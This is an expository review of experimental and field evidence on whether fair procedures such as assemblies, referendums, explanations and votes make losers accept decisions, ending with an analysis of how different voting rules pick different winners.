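In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) tested whether using a citizens' assembly makes people more willing to accept a decision they dislike. They chose Ireland because assemblies there have dealt with prominent issues, including abortion and same-sex marriage, and about two thirds of voters had heard of one. The 1,309 participants read about a plan to pay every adult €200 a week and said whether they supported it. All of them then read that the final decision had gone against them.

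The experimenters varied whether parliament or voters in a referendum made that decision. They also varied the role of an assembly. Some participants read about a decision made without an assembly, some about an assembly whose advice prevailed, and some about an assembly whose advice parliament or the voters overruled. The averages below follow from the published regression coefficients.

| How the decision came about | Perceived fairness (0 to 10) | Acceptance (0 to 10) |
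|---|---|---|
| Parliament, no assembly | 4.70 | 5.52 |
| Parliament, overruling an assembly | 5.01 | 5.58 |
| Parliament, following an assembly | 5.94 | 6.32 |
| Referendum, no assembly | 6.30 | 6.79 |
| Referendum, overruling an assembly | 6.88 | 7.00 |
| Referendum, following an assembly | 6.94 | 7.12 |

Averaged across decisions by parliament and by referendum, an assembly whose advice prevailed raised losers' perceived fairness by 0.96 points and their acceptance by 0.58. An assembly whose advice did not prevail raised perceived fairness by 0.45 points but, as in earlier cases where people thought better of the process, had no clear effect on acceptance.

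Governments often overrule assemblies. Germann and colleagues report that the French government rejected 53 percent of the recommendations from a citizens' convention on climate and weakened or changed another 37 percent. In their experiment, they found no evidence that ignoring an assembly leaves losers less accepting than never holding one. But participants only read a short description and did not experience the months of publicity that might make people angry at being ignored.

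It is harder to establish why following the advice helped, because the decision went against every participant. The assembly had therefore disagreed with the participant whenever its advice was followed and agreed whenever it was overruled. When the advice was followed, participants learned both that the authorities had listened to citizens and that a group of well-informed citizens disagreed with them. If that disagreement made some participants doubt their opinion of the plan, part of the 0.58 comes from persuasion about the policy rather than from a fairer process. Asking participants again whether they supported the plan would have helped to separate the two.

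The referendum raised acceptance about twice as much as even a successful assembly did. Its gain of 1.17 points out of 10 equals about 0.12 on the Swedish scale, nearly five times the gain in the begging experiment. One difference is that the Irish sample contained only losers, and losers' fairness ratings had responded more strongly than winners' in the begging experiment. Another is that Ireland had held 19 referendums since the turn of the millennium, so voters there may see a referendum as the normal way to settle a major question.

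Nobody in this experiment won, so it cannot show how the gain compares with the effect of winning. The earlier Irish experiment on repeated losses allows a rough comparison. Losing the first vote in that experiment reduced acceptance by 1.79 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.30 of the range. If the two samples are comparable, a referendum offset about two fifths of the drop in acceptance caused by losing, far more than the Swedish results suggest.

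The gains came mainly from people with little trust in politicians, especially for assemblies. This is encouraging because an authority would find these people the hardest to reassure by other means. How strongly participants held their opinions and how important they considered the policy made no difference. However, the sample underrepresented people with little education or interest in politics, who might pay less attention to how a decision was made.

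### Explaining a decision to people who dislike it

Assemblies and referendums take time and money. An authority could signal fairness with less of both by explaining its decision in a way that takes the losing side seriously.

Robinson and Evans (2025), in *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?*, tried this with written court rulings in two American survey experiments with 861 and 1,785 participants. In the first, people watched a video of a car chase that ended when police ran the driver off the road. In the second, the video showed an anti-abortion protest outside a clinic. Participants in both experiments then read a news story in which a court ruled for one side or the other.

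Some participants read an even-handed opinion, in which the judges called the case difficult, said the loser had made a good point and admitted that the winner had exaggerated. Others read a one-sided opinion, in which the judges called the right answer obvious and claimed that anyone would see the facts as they did.

In the first experiment, even-handed reasoning raised ratings of the court's fairness by 5 percent, while agreeing with the decision raised them by 20 percent. In the second, the figures were 3 percent and 33 percent. Even-handed reasoning had no effect on support for courts as institutions in either experiment. The even-handed and one-sided opinions also differed starkly. A real court that tried to be more considerate would usually start from something better than the one-sided opinion, so it could expect to gain less.

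The comparison with agreement is less trustworthy than the Swedish one because Robinson and Evans asked people whether they agreed with the ruling only after they had read the judges' reasons. Esaiasson and colleagues asked people what they wanted before they learned the decision. If a considerate opinion persuaded someone that the court was right, Robinson and Evans's analysis would count her higher fairness rating as an effect of agreement rather than of the reasoning. People who trust courts may also be more likely both to agree with a ruling and to call it fair.

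Many readers did not notice the style. On average, participants correctly answered about two thirds of the questions about it, such as whether the court had found the case difficult. The effect on perceived fairness was larger among those who answered correctly, but even they did not become more supportive of courts. Robinson and Evans also chose disputes that divide Americans along cultural lines, and considerate reasoning might have more effect in a less divisive dispute, such as one about parking.

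An experiment with Swedish adults suggests that explanations from politicians can increase acceptance. Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2016), in *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction*, asked people to imagine that politicians were about to make it easier for immigrants to stay permanently in Sweden. The politicians then either went ahead with the proposal or withdrew it. Some participants read that there was little public debate. Others read that there was a wide debate, which the politicians followed closely, and another group read that the politicians also explained their reasoning.

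Listening and explaining made people more willing to accept the decision, provided they believed that the politicians had paid attention to them. Both worked better than doing what participants thought the majority wanted. But losers, the people the politicians most needed to convince, were much less likely than winners to believe that the politicians had paid attention, even though the vignette said they had. In the model, arrow *C* was working against arrow *A*.

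### Do people want influence or results?

A referendum changes both who decides and what people expect the decision to be. Someone may prefer a vote because she values having a say, or because she thinks most voters agree with her. Political scientists distinguish input legitimacy, which comes from people's part in making a decision, from output legitimacy, which comes from its results.

Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reported two survey experiments with members of the general population. Respondents found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, but having influence over it generally made no difference. As Engel, Mittone and Morreale (2023) describe the design in *Outcomes or participation?*, a substantial sum of money would go either to charity or to one participant by raffle. The experimenter told some participants that they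 had a say in the choice, then assigned the outcome at random. One person among many survey respondents has very little influence, so this is perhaps not the best test of whether people value it.

Engel and colleagues measured what people paid rather than what they said they would accept. In a laboratory at the University of Trento in Italy, 98 participants each earned up to 100 units of experimental money by moving on-screen sliders. The experimenters asked for a tax of 30 units but made clear that nobody would check or punish anyone who paid less.

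The tax went to one or more of ten public bodies. Participants marked which of these they were content to support. Almost all of them accepted the Red Cross and the local hospital, but few accepted the army or the tax authority. The regimes differed in how the participants' approvals affected where the money went:

| Regime | Who received the tax | Average tax paid, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed | One body chosen at random | 4.3 |
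| Winner takes all | The body with the most approvals | 8.2 |
| Gold, silver, bronze | The top three, in shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 | 10.9 |
| Proportional | Every approved body, in proportion to its approvals | 11.5 |

Participants paid nearly twice as much tax when the money went to the most popular body as when the recipient was chosen at random, and they paid even more when several bodies shared the money. They were willing to give up between 4 and 5 units of their earnings to escape the imposed regime.

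That result is weaker evidence for input legitimacy than it looks, because taking approvals into account also made the money much more likely to go to the Red Cross or the hospital. Most participants correctly expected these two to be the favourites, so those who liked them had a good reason to pay for the vote even if they did not value having a say. Whether participants were comfortable with the bodies they expected to win explained nearly all of their willingness to pay for a different regime.

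*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026), a discussion paper from the Max Planck Institute in Bonn, uses this experiment to argue that people seek a say in decisions (input legitimacy) as a means to good outcomes (output legitimacy). What participants paid to change regime fits that argument reasonably well. The tax payments support it less well, because the regime still affected how much participants paid after Engel and colleagues controlled for whether they liked the expected winners. Some people seem to have paid more tax because they had a say, whatever they expected it to achieve.

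This remaining effect is some of the better evidence that people value influence for its own sake, because participants gave up real money. But the evidence is modest. The researchers ran out of volunteers before reaching the 134 participants they had planned for. Each participant also stated a tax payment for all four regimes, and seeing the regimes side by side may itself have encouraged people to treat them differently.

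Participants in Engel and colleagues' study paid more when they had more influence, and about one unit more for each additional recipient they found acceptable. The two effects added up, so people who disliked most of the recipients paid more with a vote than without one, but still less than people who liked them. The researchers had also expected influence to compensate people for disliking the projects their taxes funded, but it did not.

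## Do the effects appear when real groups make real decisions?

Most of the decisions in these experiments were imaginary, and the real ones involved small sums, such as the money the Gothenburg classes gave away or kept. People have more to lose when a village decides where to build a road or a rail authority wants their land. They also learn far more about the procedure than they would from a short description, because they argue with neighbours, meet officials and hear promises. The procedure could therefore matter more or less when the stakes are real than it did in the experiments.

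Researchers have measured people's satisfaction, trust in institutions and, less often, behaviour after real group decisions. Most of the evidence on behaviour comes from games with small prizes. Few studies of any kind report results separately for the losing side, so an average improvement may be weak evidence about the people whose acceptance is in doubt.

### Villages that voted on their own projects

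In late 2005, 49 Indonesian villages were choosing which building projects to propose to a national development programme. Each village put forward one general project and one that only its women chose. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, assigned 17 of the villages at random to decide by direct vote. The other 32 decided at meetings of representatives, as the programme normally required.

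In both groups, each hamlet (a cluster of houses within the village) nominated its own projects, but different people made the final choice. About 48 people attended a typical meeting, most of them officials or representatives of local groups. In the voting villages, an average of 807 people took part, or 79 percent of those eligible. The project with the most votes won, even without a majority.

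Voting barely changed the type of general project that villages chose. Roads and bridges made up 59 percent of the choices in voting villages and 61 percent in the others. Voting did shift the women's projects to poorer hamlets. More of the women's projects were also roads, but this change in project types could be due to chance.

Villagers nevertheless rated the decisions more highly when they had voted. The table shows how much voting raised their ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share who said they would help with the building work.

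| Effect of a vote instead of a meeting | General project: men | General project: women | Women's project: men | Women's project: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proposal was fair | 0.094 | 0.118 | 0.011 | 0.070 |
| The choice matched my wishes | 0.107 | 0.104 | 0.010 | 0.071 |
| Would contribute labour | 0.185 | 0.230 | 0.112 | 0.070 |

Men had no say in the women's project under either procedure, and voting did not noticeably change how they rated it. This suggests that villagers' ratings rose because they took part, rather than because an election had put the whole village in a good mood. Promised labour does not follow the same pattern, but neither estimate for the women's project is distinguishable from zero.

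Olken also checked whether voting villages were happier because they had chosen better projects. Adjusting for each project's type, its location and how well it suited the respondent reduced the average effect on perceived fairness only from 0.060 to 0.049.

In one of these analyses, voting added 0.050 to people's sense that the choice matched their wishes, and seeing their favourite project win added 0.082. The effect of winning was less than twice that of the procedure, compared with nearly nine times in the Swedish experiments. But the question was not about acceptance, and the measure is probably not very sensitive to losing, since it rose by only 0.082 when people got their favourite project. Villagers also named their favourite after the decision, so some may have picked the winning project because it had won.

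The adjusted estimate also averages villagers who got their favourite project with those who did not, so it does not show the effect on losers alone. If a third of the villagers were winners and the losers' fairness ratings did not rise, the winners' ratings would have had to rise by 0.18 to produce the average of 0.06. That is possible, but villages had between four and five hamlets on average, and almost everyone Olken interviewed wanted a project in their own hamlet. Many villagers must have been disappointed, so some losers probably viewed the decision more favourably too.

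Some losers may have been promised something in return. One village head persuaded residents of Hamlet Four to vote for Hamlet Five's project by promising to lobby the district government for a road for them later. Villagers in voting villages were 34 percentage points more likely to say someone had lobbied them. Olken found almost no sign of direct payments, but a survey soon after the vote would miss a road that might be built a few years later. If such promises were common, part of the procedure's apparent benefit came from a better outcome for the losers.

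The benefit was also concentrated in poor villages. In a village poorer than 90 percent of the others, voting raised perceived fairness by about 0.13, while in one richer than 90 percent of them it had no effect. Perhaps a vote means more to people who have had little say before. Until 1998, village heads under President Suharto had almost complete control of local spending. This idea would help explain why referendums achieved so little in Sweden, but it does not fit Ireland, where voters were used to referendums and one still raised acceptance substantially.

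Overall, 84 percent of people in voting villages said they would contribute labour, compared with 70 percent in the others. These were only intentions, and Olken's data collection had ended by the time the programme funded 12 of the 49 general projects. Voting did not change approval of the village head or the president, so people's satisfaction with the decision did not extend to those in power.

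### Trust after a referendum and a railway dispute

Olken could assign procedures at random, which is seldom possible for a real referendum. In *The Winner Takes It All*, Marien and Kern (2017) instead surveyed people in a Belgian neighbourhood that held a local referendum and in a comparison neighbourhood. If support for the political system changes more in the first neighbourhood, the referendum is a plausible cause, because national news and the general mood would have affected both.

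Political support rose only among people on the winning side. This poses a problem for procedural justice theory because winners and losers voted under the same rules. If the chance to vote were enough to raise support, it should have risen among losers too. However, the study covers only one referendum, and a local event in either neighbourhood could have affected the comparison. It also measured attitudes to the political system, so losers may have accepted the decision even if their support for the system did not rise.

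Losing a referendum can also reduce people's support for holding referendums at all. Brummel (2020), in *'You Can't Always Get What You Want'*, found this drop among losers in nearly all the cases studied, and very little evidence that support rose among winners. The losing side may therefore be less willing to settle the next dispute by referendum.

Losers had more at stake in a dispute over a Swedish railway. A faster line along the Swedish west coast was supposed to open with the bridge to Denmark in July 2000, but more than a third of the line was unfinished when the bridge opened. All 13 municipal governments along the route supported the project, but many residents did not, because the new tracks would bring noise and risk and cut through their towns. Some appealed against the routing decisions or refused to give up their land.

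Grimes (2005), in *Democracy's Infrastructure*, surveyed residents of seven of these communities in 2000 and 2002. The Swedish National Rail Administration, which was planning the line, helped fund the research. Grimes separated two judgements about the process that many surveys combine: how satisfied residents were with their own influence, and how willing they thought the Rail Administration was to respond to public concerns and explain its choices.

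Residents' trust in the Rail Administration and their acceptance of its decisions depended partly on these judgements. Overall, explanation mattered more than influence. The link between perceived fairness and consent held for residents whether or not the railway harmed them, and for both activists and people who had taken no part in the dispute.

This is some of the most relevant evidence on people who lose from a decision, because the burdens of a railway cannot be shared equally. Surveying the same people twice, as in the Chicago panel, helps to separate the effect of the process from that of long-standing trust. It also allows a test of the reverse possibility, that trust in 2000 predicts a resident's later view of the process. Grimes concluded from these surveys in *Organizing consent* (2006) that judgements of fairness influence both trust and acceptance.

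But nobody assigned the procedures at random. If planners moved the tracks away from one street, its residents might both praise the process and accept the decision because they got a better route. Accepting a decision in a survey is also very different from withdrawing an appeal. Grimes found that communities rated the process as fairer where the Rail Administration had informed residents and engaged in dialogue, which suggests an authority can influence these judgements. With only seven communities, though, it is hard to separate the effect of the dialogue from other local differences.

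### Taking part in writing a constitution

Few collective decisions last longer than a constitution, and governments drafting one now usually invite the public to contribute. Hirschl and Hudson (2024) point out in *A Fair Process Matters* that these contributions rarely change the text much. It is therefore puzzling that public participation should increase support for a constitution.

Two earlier studies of public participation in constitution-making had different results. In Uganda, Devra Moehler found that taking part did not make people regard the constitution as more legitimate. In Tunisia, which adopted a new constitution in 2014, Tofigh Maboudi and Ghazal Nadi found that participants were more likely than others to support it. But they counted following the news as participation. Only 6 percent of respondents had attended a meeting about the draft, and 5 percent had worked to influence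 it. People who already liked the constitution may also have been more inclined to follow the debate, so the survey could not establish that participation increased support.

Hirschl and Hudson tried to separate the effect of taking part from the effect of seeing the process as fair. In 2021 they ran two survey experiments in six countries, contacting participants more than once. Taking part had little effect on support for the constitution, but signs that the process as a whole was fair had a significant positive effect.

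This looks like the opposite of the Indonesian result, where ratings rose only among those who could vote. The difference may be that a villager with a ballot had a small share of decision control, while someone who submits a suggestion for a constitution has only voice. Hirschl and Hudson's result also resembles that of the Irish experiment on citizens' assemblies, in which people responded to a process that other citizens had taken part in.

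Losers are harder to identify when a country adopts a constitution. A person may dislike one article and welcome the next, or accept the whole text but resent that nobody used her suggestion. One participant in South Africa's constitutional process in 1995 wrote several letters complaining that his contributions had been ineffective. Researchers cannot tell from general support for a constitution how people feel about the parts they opposed.

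Hirschl and Hudson conclude that participation can increase support whether or not it affects the text, as long as the process appears fair. The finding may reassure drafters who cannot use thousands of conflicting suggestions. It also means a government could gain support from a consultation it never intended to use.

Combining many studies can show how losers react only if the original researchers reported on them. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of democratic innovations on citizens*, Theuwis, Jacobs and van Ham gathered 44 studies published between 1980 and 2021 to assess how new forms of participation affect political support. This kind of analysis can show whether the average effect is positive and how much it varies. But the same average could come from a moderate gain for everyone or a large gain for winners alone, and the Belgian referendum suggests that the second is realistic.

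### Does a rule work better because people voted for it?

Attitudes are an indirect guide to whether people will obey a rule. Swiss cantons with more democratic participation have less tax evasion, but their residents may differ from those of other cantons in many ways. The same problem can arise in a laboratory, because groups that vote for a rule contain more people who favour it, and those people might have behaved well even if the rule had been imposed on them.

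Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, avoided this problem. They put 276 students into groups of four and had them play a game in pairs for money. If both players cooperated, each earned 50 points, and if neither did, each earned 40. A player who exploited a cooperative partner earned 60 and left the partner with 10. After ten rounds, the students voted on whether to cut the exploiter's 60 points to 48, in effect a fine.

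Everyone voted, but a computer then decided at random whether to count each group's votes. If it ignored them, it decided at random whether to introduce the fine. The students learned whether they had the fine and whether their votes had counted. Among students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, the experimenters could therefore compare those whose group had chosen it with those on whom the computer had imposed it.

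| Cooperated in the first round with the fine | Group voted it in | Computer imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Students who voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Students who voted against it | 41% | 42% |
| All students | 72% | 50% |

The gap in the bottom row reflects both the effect of voting and the larger share of supporters in groups that chose the fine. The first row removes that difference in share by including only supporters, and the fine still worked better when their group had voted it in, by 24 percentage points.

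Among the losers, shown in the second row, the vote made no difference at first. But only 17 students voted against a fine that their group then adopted, so the experiment could have missed an effect of more than 20 points in either direction.

Over all ten rounds, opponents of the fine cooperated 44 percent of the time when the group had chosen it and 26 percent when the computer had. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute this difference partly to opponents in the voting groups meeting more partners who cooperated. A vote might therefore lead losers to cooperate more by making winners more cooperative, even if the vote has no direct effect on the losers.

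Supporters may have cooperated for reasons other than the legitimacy of the vote. With the fine in place, a player who cared only about money should have cooperated only if she was about 94 percent sure that her partner would too. Winning a vote may have given supporters that confidence. In extra sessions, the experimenters told some students that at least two people in their group had voted for the fine, which the computer then imposed. Supporters cooperated only 62.5 percent of the time, so knowing how others had voted does not fully explain the effect. But a shared decision might have made cooperation seem like the obvious choice.

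A later experiment fits that interpretation. In *The Democracy Effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019) confirmed the original result with a new method of analysis. But they found no benefit from voting when participants did a real task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort, so they had no financial reason to worry about what others would do. If a vote works mainly by helping people coordinate, it will do less for a rule that each person can follow or break alone.

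### When someone tampers with the vote

*Corrupted Votes and Rule Compliance* (Apffelstaedt and Freundt, 2022) describes a further experiment, in which people had no need to coordinate but the procedure still mattered. Groups of 100 people took part in an online lottery for £100. Half of each group would receive ten tickets each and the rest none. Before learning which half they were in, participants decided whether, if they received tickets, they would give three to someone who had none. Three tickets were worth 60 pence on average.

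They then voted on whether the code of conduct for a second round should be to give or not to give. Nobody enforced the code. In one group, the majority decided. In three others, the experimenters interfered by charging people 20 pence to have their vote counted, offering them 20 pence to reverse it, or excluding anyone with a household income of £40,000 or less.

Each kind of interference reduced compliance with the rule to give by 9 to 12 percentage points. On average, the drop was about as large as when the experimenters imposed the rule without an election.

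| Participants | Followed the rule to give after a fair vote | Average change after interference |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85% | −11 points |
| Did not give in the first round | 66% | −23 points |
| Voted for the rule | 96% | −11 points |
| Voted against the rule | 56% | −9 points |

People were less likely to comply if the interference had taken away their vote or if they thought it had distorted the result. The interference never changed which rule won, and it shifted the vote shares by only 3 to 11 points, but participants did not know this. Their beliefs about what other people would do did not explain the drop in compliance, so coordination is an unlikely cause.

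Interference had no clear effect on whether people followed the rule not to give. About 70 percent of participants followed that rule after a fair vote, and their choices depended strongly on what they expected others to do. Perhaps people need less persuading to follow a rule that lets them keep their tickets. If so, the fairness of a vote matters most when a rule requires a sacrifice, as a tax does.

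The results for losers are less certain. The 9-point fall among people who had voted against giving could be due to chance, because there were only 109 of them across the four groups. The steepest fall was among people who had kept their tickets in the first round but then voted for a rule to give. They needed a reason to follow the rule they supported, so tampering with the vote may have discouraged them from following it more than it discouraged the rule's opponents.

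The opponents' behaviour also suggests that a rule influences people to some extent however it was adopted. Only about one in six opponents were willing to give in the first round. That rose to 56 percent after a fair vote for giving and to about 47 percent after a corrupted one. Most of the increase therefore did not depend on the vote being fair, though some of it may have causes other than the rule, since Apffelstaedt and Freundt had also shown participants how people in an earlier study behaved.

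These opponents made their choice before they knew which rule had won, because the experimenters asked everyone in advance what they would do under each rule. Participants knew that their votes might not count, but someone who agrees in advance to follow a rule she opposes may feel differently once the other side has won.

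## What does the theory predict about which voting rules people will accept?

Most of the votes in these experiments were between two options, and the option with more votes won. That leaves little to dispute about how to count the votes. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only method that works for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and always lets one changed vote break a tie. With three or more options, reasonable methods can pick different winners, so a group also has to agree on which method to use.

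Psychologists did not develop procedural justice theory to choose between voting rules, but its elements still have implications for that choice.

### The ballot and the count

Five well-known rules differ in what voters mark and in how officials count the marks:

- Plurality: each voter picks one option, and the option with the most votes wins.
- Runoff: if no option is the first choice of more than half the voters, the top two go to a second vote, which officials can also work out from rankings.
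- Approval voting: each voter marks every option she finds acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins.
- Range voting: each voter scores every option, say from 0 to 10, and the highest average wins.
- Borda count: each voter ranks the options, an option earns a point for every rival ranked below it, and the highest total wins.

Each voting rule combines a ballot format, which is what voters mark, with an aggregation rule, which turns the marks into a decision. The two can vary separately. For example, officials could apply the Borda count, a runoff, or plurality to the same set of rankings, with plurality counting only first places.

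Goodin and List argue in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (2006) that the best counting rule may depend on the ballot. They proved that if each voter can name only one option, plurality is the only counting rule that meets May's conditions. If voters can mark several options, a similar argument favours approval voting. They also point out that changing the ballot affects what millions of voters have to do, whereas a new counting rule only requires new instructions for perhaps a few hundred officials.

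### What each element implies

The table separates inferences from the theory from a prediction that voting researchers have published.

| Element | Prediction | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Ballots that let people express more will seem fairer | Inferred from the theory |
| Neutrality | A count that people do not know or cannot follow will seem less neutral | Inferred from the theory |
| Respect | Showing people how the count used their ballots will make losers more accepting | Inferred from the theory |
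| Trust | People will object to a rule chosen by someone with a stake in the result | Inferred from the theory |
| Outcome | Rules that favour compromise will seem more legitimate | Published by voting researchers |

A plurality ballot lets a voter name her favourite but not say that she would tolerate one rival and dreads the other. Rankings let her express this, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* calls them more expressive, though it adds that ranking a long list can be very demanding. If people value expression for its own sake, they should find more expressive ballots fairer even when they lose.

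The effect may be small, because any vote already gives people a say. In the Gothenburg classes, discussion before a vote did not clearly make the vote seem fairer. A richer ballot might also disappoint people if the count leaves out most of what they wrote. They would then have a voice without influence, which did little for Ulbig's respondents.

Richer ballots also tend to be harder to understand. *How voting rules impact legitimacy* (Hausladen, Hänggli Fricker and Helbing, 2024) treats complexity and flexibility as rising together across four methods, from majority voting to a modified Borda count. Flexibility should make a method seem fairer by giving voters more voice, but complexity should make it seem less neutral. The theory cannot predict which effect will be larger unless we know how much weight people give to voice and neutrality, and those weights differed greatly between the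 Chicago interviews and the students' recalled disputes.

The prediction about respect follows from the group-value model, in which fair treatment reassures people of their standing in the group. A town could offer some of that reassurance by letting each voter look up what happened to her ballot, for example that it counted for her second choice after her favourite was eliminated.

But published rankings would also let losers work out whether a different count would have helped them, which on Folger's account would add to their resentment. Losers may not believe the explanation either, since they were the hardest to convince in Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson's Swedish experiment on politicians who listened and explained.

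People can trust or distrust the motives of those who choose a counting rule. Officials who choose the rule after seeing the ballots may thereby be able to choose the winner. The theory therefore implies that people will care who chose the rule and when, and that the same rule could satisfy losers in one town and anger them in another.

The published prediction is that voting methods designed to produce compromises gain legitimacy because even losers can accept the results, as *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) argues. In *The Impact of Consensus-Orientation on Legitimacy Ratings*, Hausladen (2021) noted that earlier studies had found higher legitimacy ratings for consensus-oriented procedures, and proposed an experiment to test whether voting methods have the same effect.

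That second argument is about participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which projects a city should fund. A city can spread its money so that more people get something they voted for. *Fair Voting Methods* reports that methods that do this improve the representation of citizens' preferences by 21.9 percent on average. If people accept the results more readily, part of the reason may be that more of them won something. But when a group can choose only one option, a compromise is an option that few people love or hate.

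### Two meanings of neutrality

Psychologists and voting theorists mean different things by "neutrality". Psychologists mean a quality that people perceive in an authority. *Utah Courts and Procedural Fairness* (2011), which applies Tyler's work to judges, describes it as consistent legal principles, unbiased decision makers and openness about how they reach decisions.

In voting theory, neutrality is an axiom, a mathematical condition that a rule either meets or fails. A neutral rule must treat the options equally, so if every voter swaps two options on the ballot, the result must swap them too. The related axiom of anonymity requires a rule to treat the voters equally, so if two people exchange ballots, the result must stay the same.

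All five rules satisfy both axioms if they can declare a tie. To break every tie, a group may have to give up one of the axioms. *Voting to Elect a Single Candidate* (Miller, 1997) mentions two ways to break ties. Giving one voter a casting vote weakens anonymity, and letting a particular candidate win all ties weakens neutrality.

The axioms therefore cover much of what psychologists mean by a lack of bias, but they give people no reason to prefer one of these five rules to another. Any difference in perceived neutrality must come from other factors, such as how familiar the rule is, how easily people can follow it, and whether its results make sense to them.

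A rule can satisfy both axioms and still produce a result that looks rigged. Suppose a town holds a runoff between X, Y and Z, with 23 voters in each half of the town:

| First choices | X | Y | Z | Who wins the runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 6 | 7 | Z, by 13 to 10, if Y's voters prefer Z to X |
| South | 6 | 10 | 7 | Z, by 13 to 10, if X's voters prefer Z to Y |
| Whole town | 16 | 16 | 14 | X or Y, because Z comes last and drops out |

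Z would win in each half of the town but loses in the town as a whole. Z's supporters could understandably suspect cheating, though there was none. The other four rules cannot produce this result, because under them the totals from the two halves add up to the totals for the whole town.

The Borda count has its own oddities. An option's supporters can lose because some voters change how they rank another option that has no chance of winning. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seven voters rank four options. A wins with 15 points, ahead of B with 14 and C with 13, and everyone ranks X last. If four of the voters move X up a place or two without changing their order of A, B and C, then C wins with 13 points and A falls to third with 11.

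Few voters will study such cases, so unfamiliarity is probably the more common problem. It is also easier to fix. New America's *The Voting Experience* cites research in which fairly brief practice made people significantly more likely to understand ranked-choice voting, a form of runoff that repeatedly eliminates the weakest option until one has a majority. New America suggests that practice may help more than written instructions. It also warns that ranked-choice voting could be harder on voters with low incomes or little education. If so, some voters could feel like outsiders even though the count satisfies anonymity.

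### One hundred ballots and three winners

Suppose 100 residents rank three plans for an empty site:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

Plurality picks A, which has 40 first choices against 35 for C and 25 for B.

Plan C wins a runoff. Plan B comes last and drops out, its 25 supporters move to C, and C beats A by 60 to 40.

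B wins under the Borda count. With three options, a first-place vote earns two points and a second-place vote earns one. Plan A gets 40 × 2 = 80 points, C gets 35 × 2 + 25 = 95, and B gets 25 × 2 + 75 = 125.

Officials who saw these ballots before choosing a rule could therefore give the site to any of the three plans. Approval voting would not produce a clear winner from these ballots, because rankings do not show which plans people find acceptable. A would win with 40 approvals if everyone approved only their first choice, but B would win with 100 if everyone approved their top two.

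Each result gives someone a reasonable complaint. The plurality winner is the last choice of 60 residents, and the Borda winner has the fewest first choices.

Both losing sides have a complaint about the runoff. A's supporters see their plan lead the first count and then lose. According to *Insights from Maine and Other States Brief*, this happened in Maine's 2018 congressional election, when a Democrat unseated a Republican who had led on first preferences. Cerrone and McClintock (2023), in *Come‐from‐behind victories under ranked‐choice voting and runoff*, attribute dissatisfaction with such results to a bias towards the status quo. American voters are used to plurality voting, so they may see the early leader as the rightful winner.

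B's supporters can point out that B would have beaten A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35 in a direct vote. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner. The runoff used the second choices of only the 25 people whose favourite dropped out. The other 75 residents all ranked B second. They could express more than on a plurality ballot, but their extra rankings did not affect the result.

### What is a second choice worth?

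The Swedish experiments suggest that acceptance depends mainly on whether people get the outcome they want. But with three options, the number of losers depends on the definition of losing:

| | A wins (plurality) | C wins (runoff) | B wins (Borda) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who lose their first choice | 60 | 65 | 75 |
| Residents who get their last choice | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Average score if only a first choice counts | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
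| Average score if a second choice counts half | 0.40 | 0.475 | 0.625 |

Plurality produces the fewest losers and Borda the most if a loser is anyone whose first choice did not win, but if we count only people who got their last choice, plurality produces 60 losers and Borda none.

Which plan has the highest average value depends on how much residents value their second choice. Suppose a first choice is worth 1 to a resident, a last choice 0, and a second choice *s*, between 0 and 1. Nobody ranks A second, so A always averages 0.40. Plan C averages 0.35 + 0.25*s*, and B averages 0.25 + 0.75*s*. All three averages equal 0.40 when *s* is 0.2. Below that value, A has the highest average and B the lowest, and above it the order reverses.

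The assumptions of this calculation nearly determine its result. Plurality picks the option with the most first choices, so it must do best when only first choices count. With three options, the Borda count gives a second place half the points of a first place, so it must do best when a second choice is worth half. The theory can favour either rule depending on the value of *s*, which it does not specify.

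People do seem to treat rankings as evidence of how much others stand to lose. *Interpreting the Will of the People*, an earlier version of Ambühl and Bernheim's *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes* (2024), reports that people use rankings to infer how much an option is worth to someone. But the participants were deciding how a group should combine its members' preferences, and a person can think a compromise is right for the group and still resent it when she loses the plan she wanted.

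*Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) makes a related distinction about participatory budgeting. People may rate a result by how many of their own projects won, or by general features such as whether the money is spread reasonably across districts. Of two residents who judge by general features, one might be content with B because it is nobody's last choice, and the other might prefer A because it has the most first choices.

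The value of *s* probably also varies between people and issues. It may be near 1 for a resident who mildly prefers a park to a playground, and near 0 for someone who considers both alternatives to her first choice morally wrong. A rule that favours compromise would benefit the second person little.

Range voting asks people for this information directly. If everyone gave a first choice 10, a last choice 0 and a second choice the same score in between, B would win whenever that score was above 2. But people may exaggerate to help their favourite, so scores on real ballots are an unreliable guide to how they will feel about losing. For example, if everyone valued a second choice at 5 but A's supporters scored B at 0, their last choice, C, would win with 475 points, against 425 for B and 400 for A.

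The Swedish station experiment by Esaiasson and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of these effects. Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by 0.397, and using a referendum instead of experts raised it by 0.097. If only a first choice counts, A's average is 0.15 higher than B's, so average acceptance would be 0.15 × 0.397 = 0.060 higher with A. If a second choice counts half, B's average is 0.225 higher, so average acceptance would be 0.225 × 0.397 = 0.089 higher with B.

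The choice of winner could therefore change average acceptance by nearly as much as letting people vote at all, but the direction depends on *s*. The perceived fairness of the count probably matters less, because the 0.097 comes from comparing a vote with no vote, and plurality, runoff and Borda are all votes. When Esaiasson and colleagues kept the same arrangement but varied how it worked, the median gain was only 0.015.

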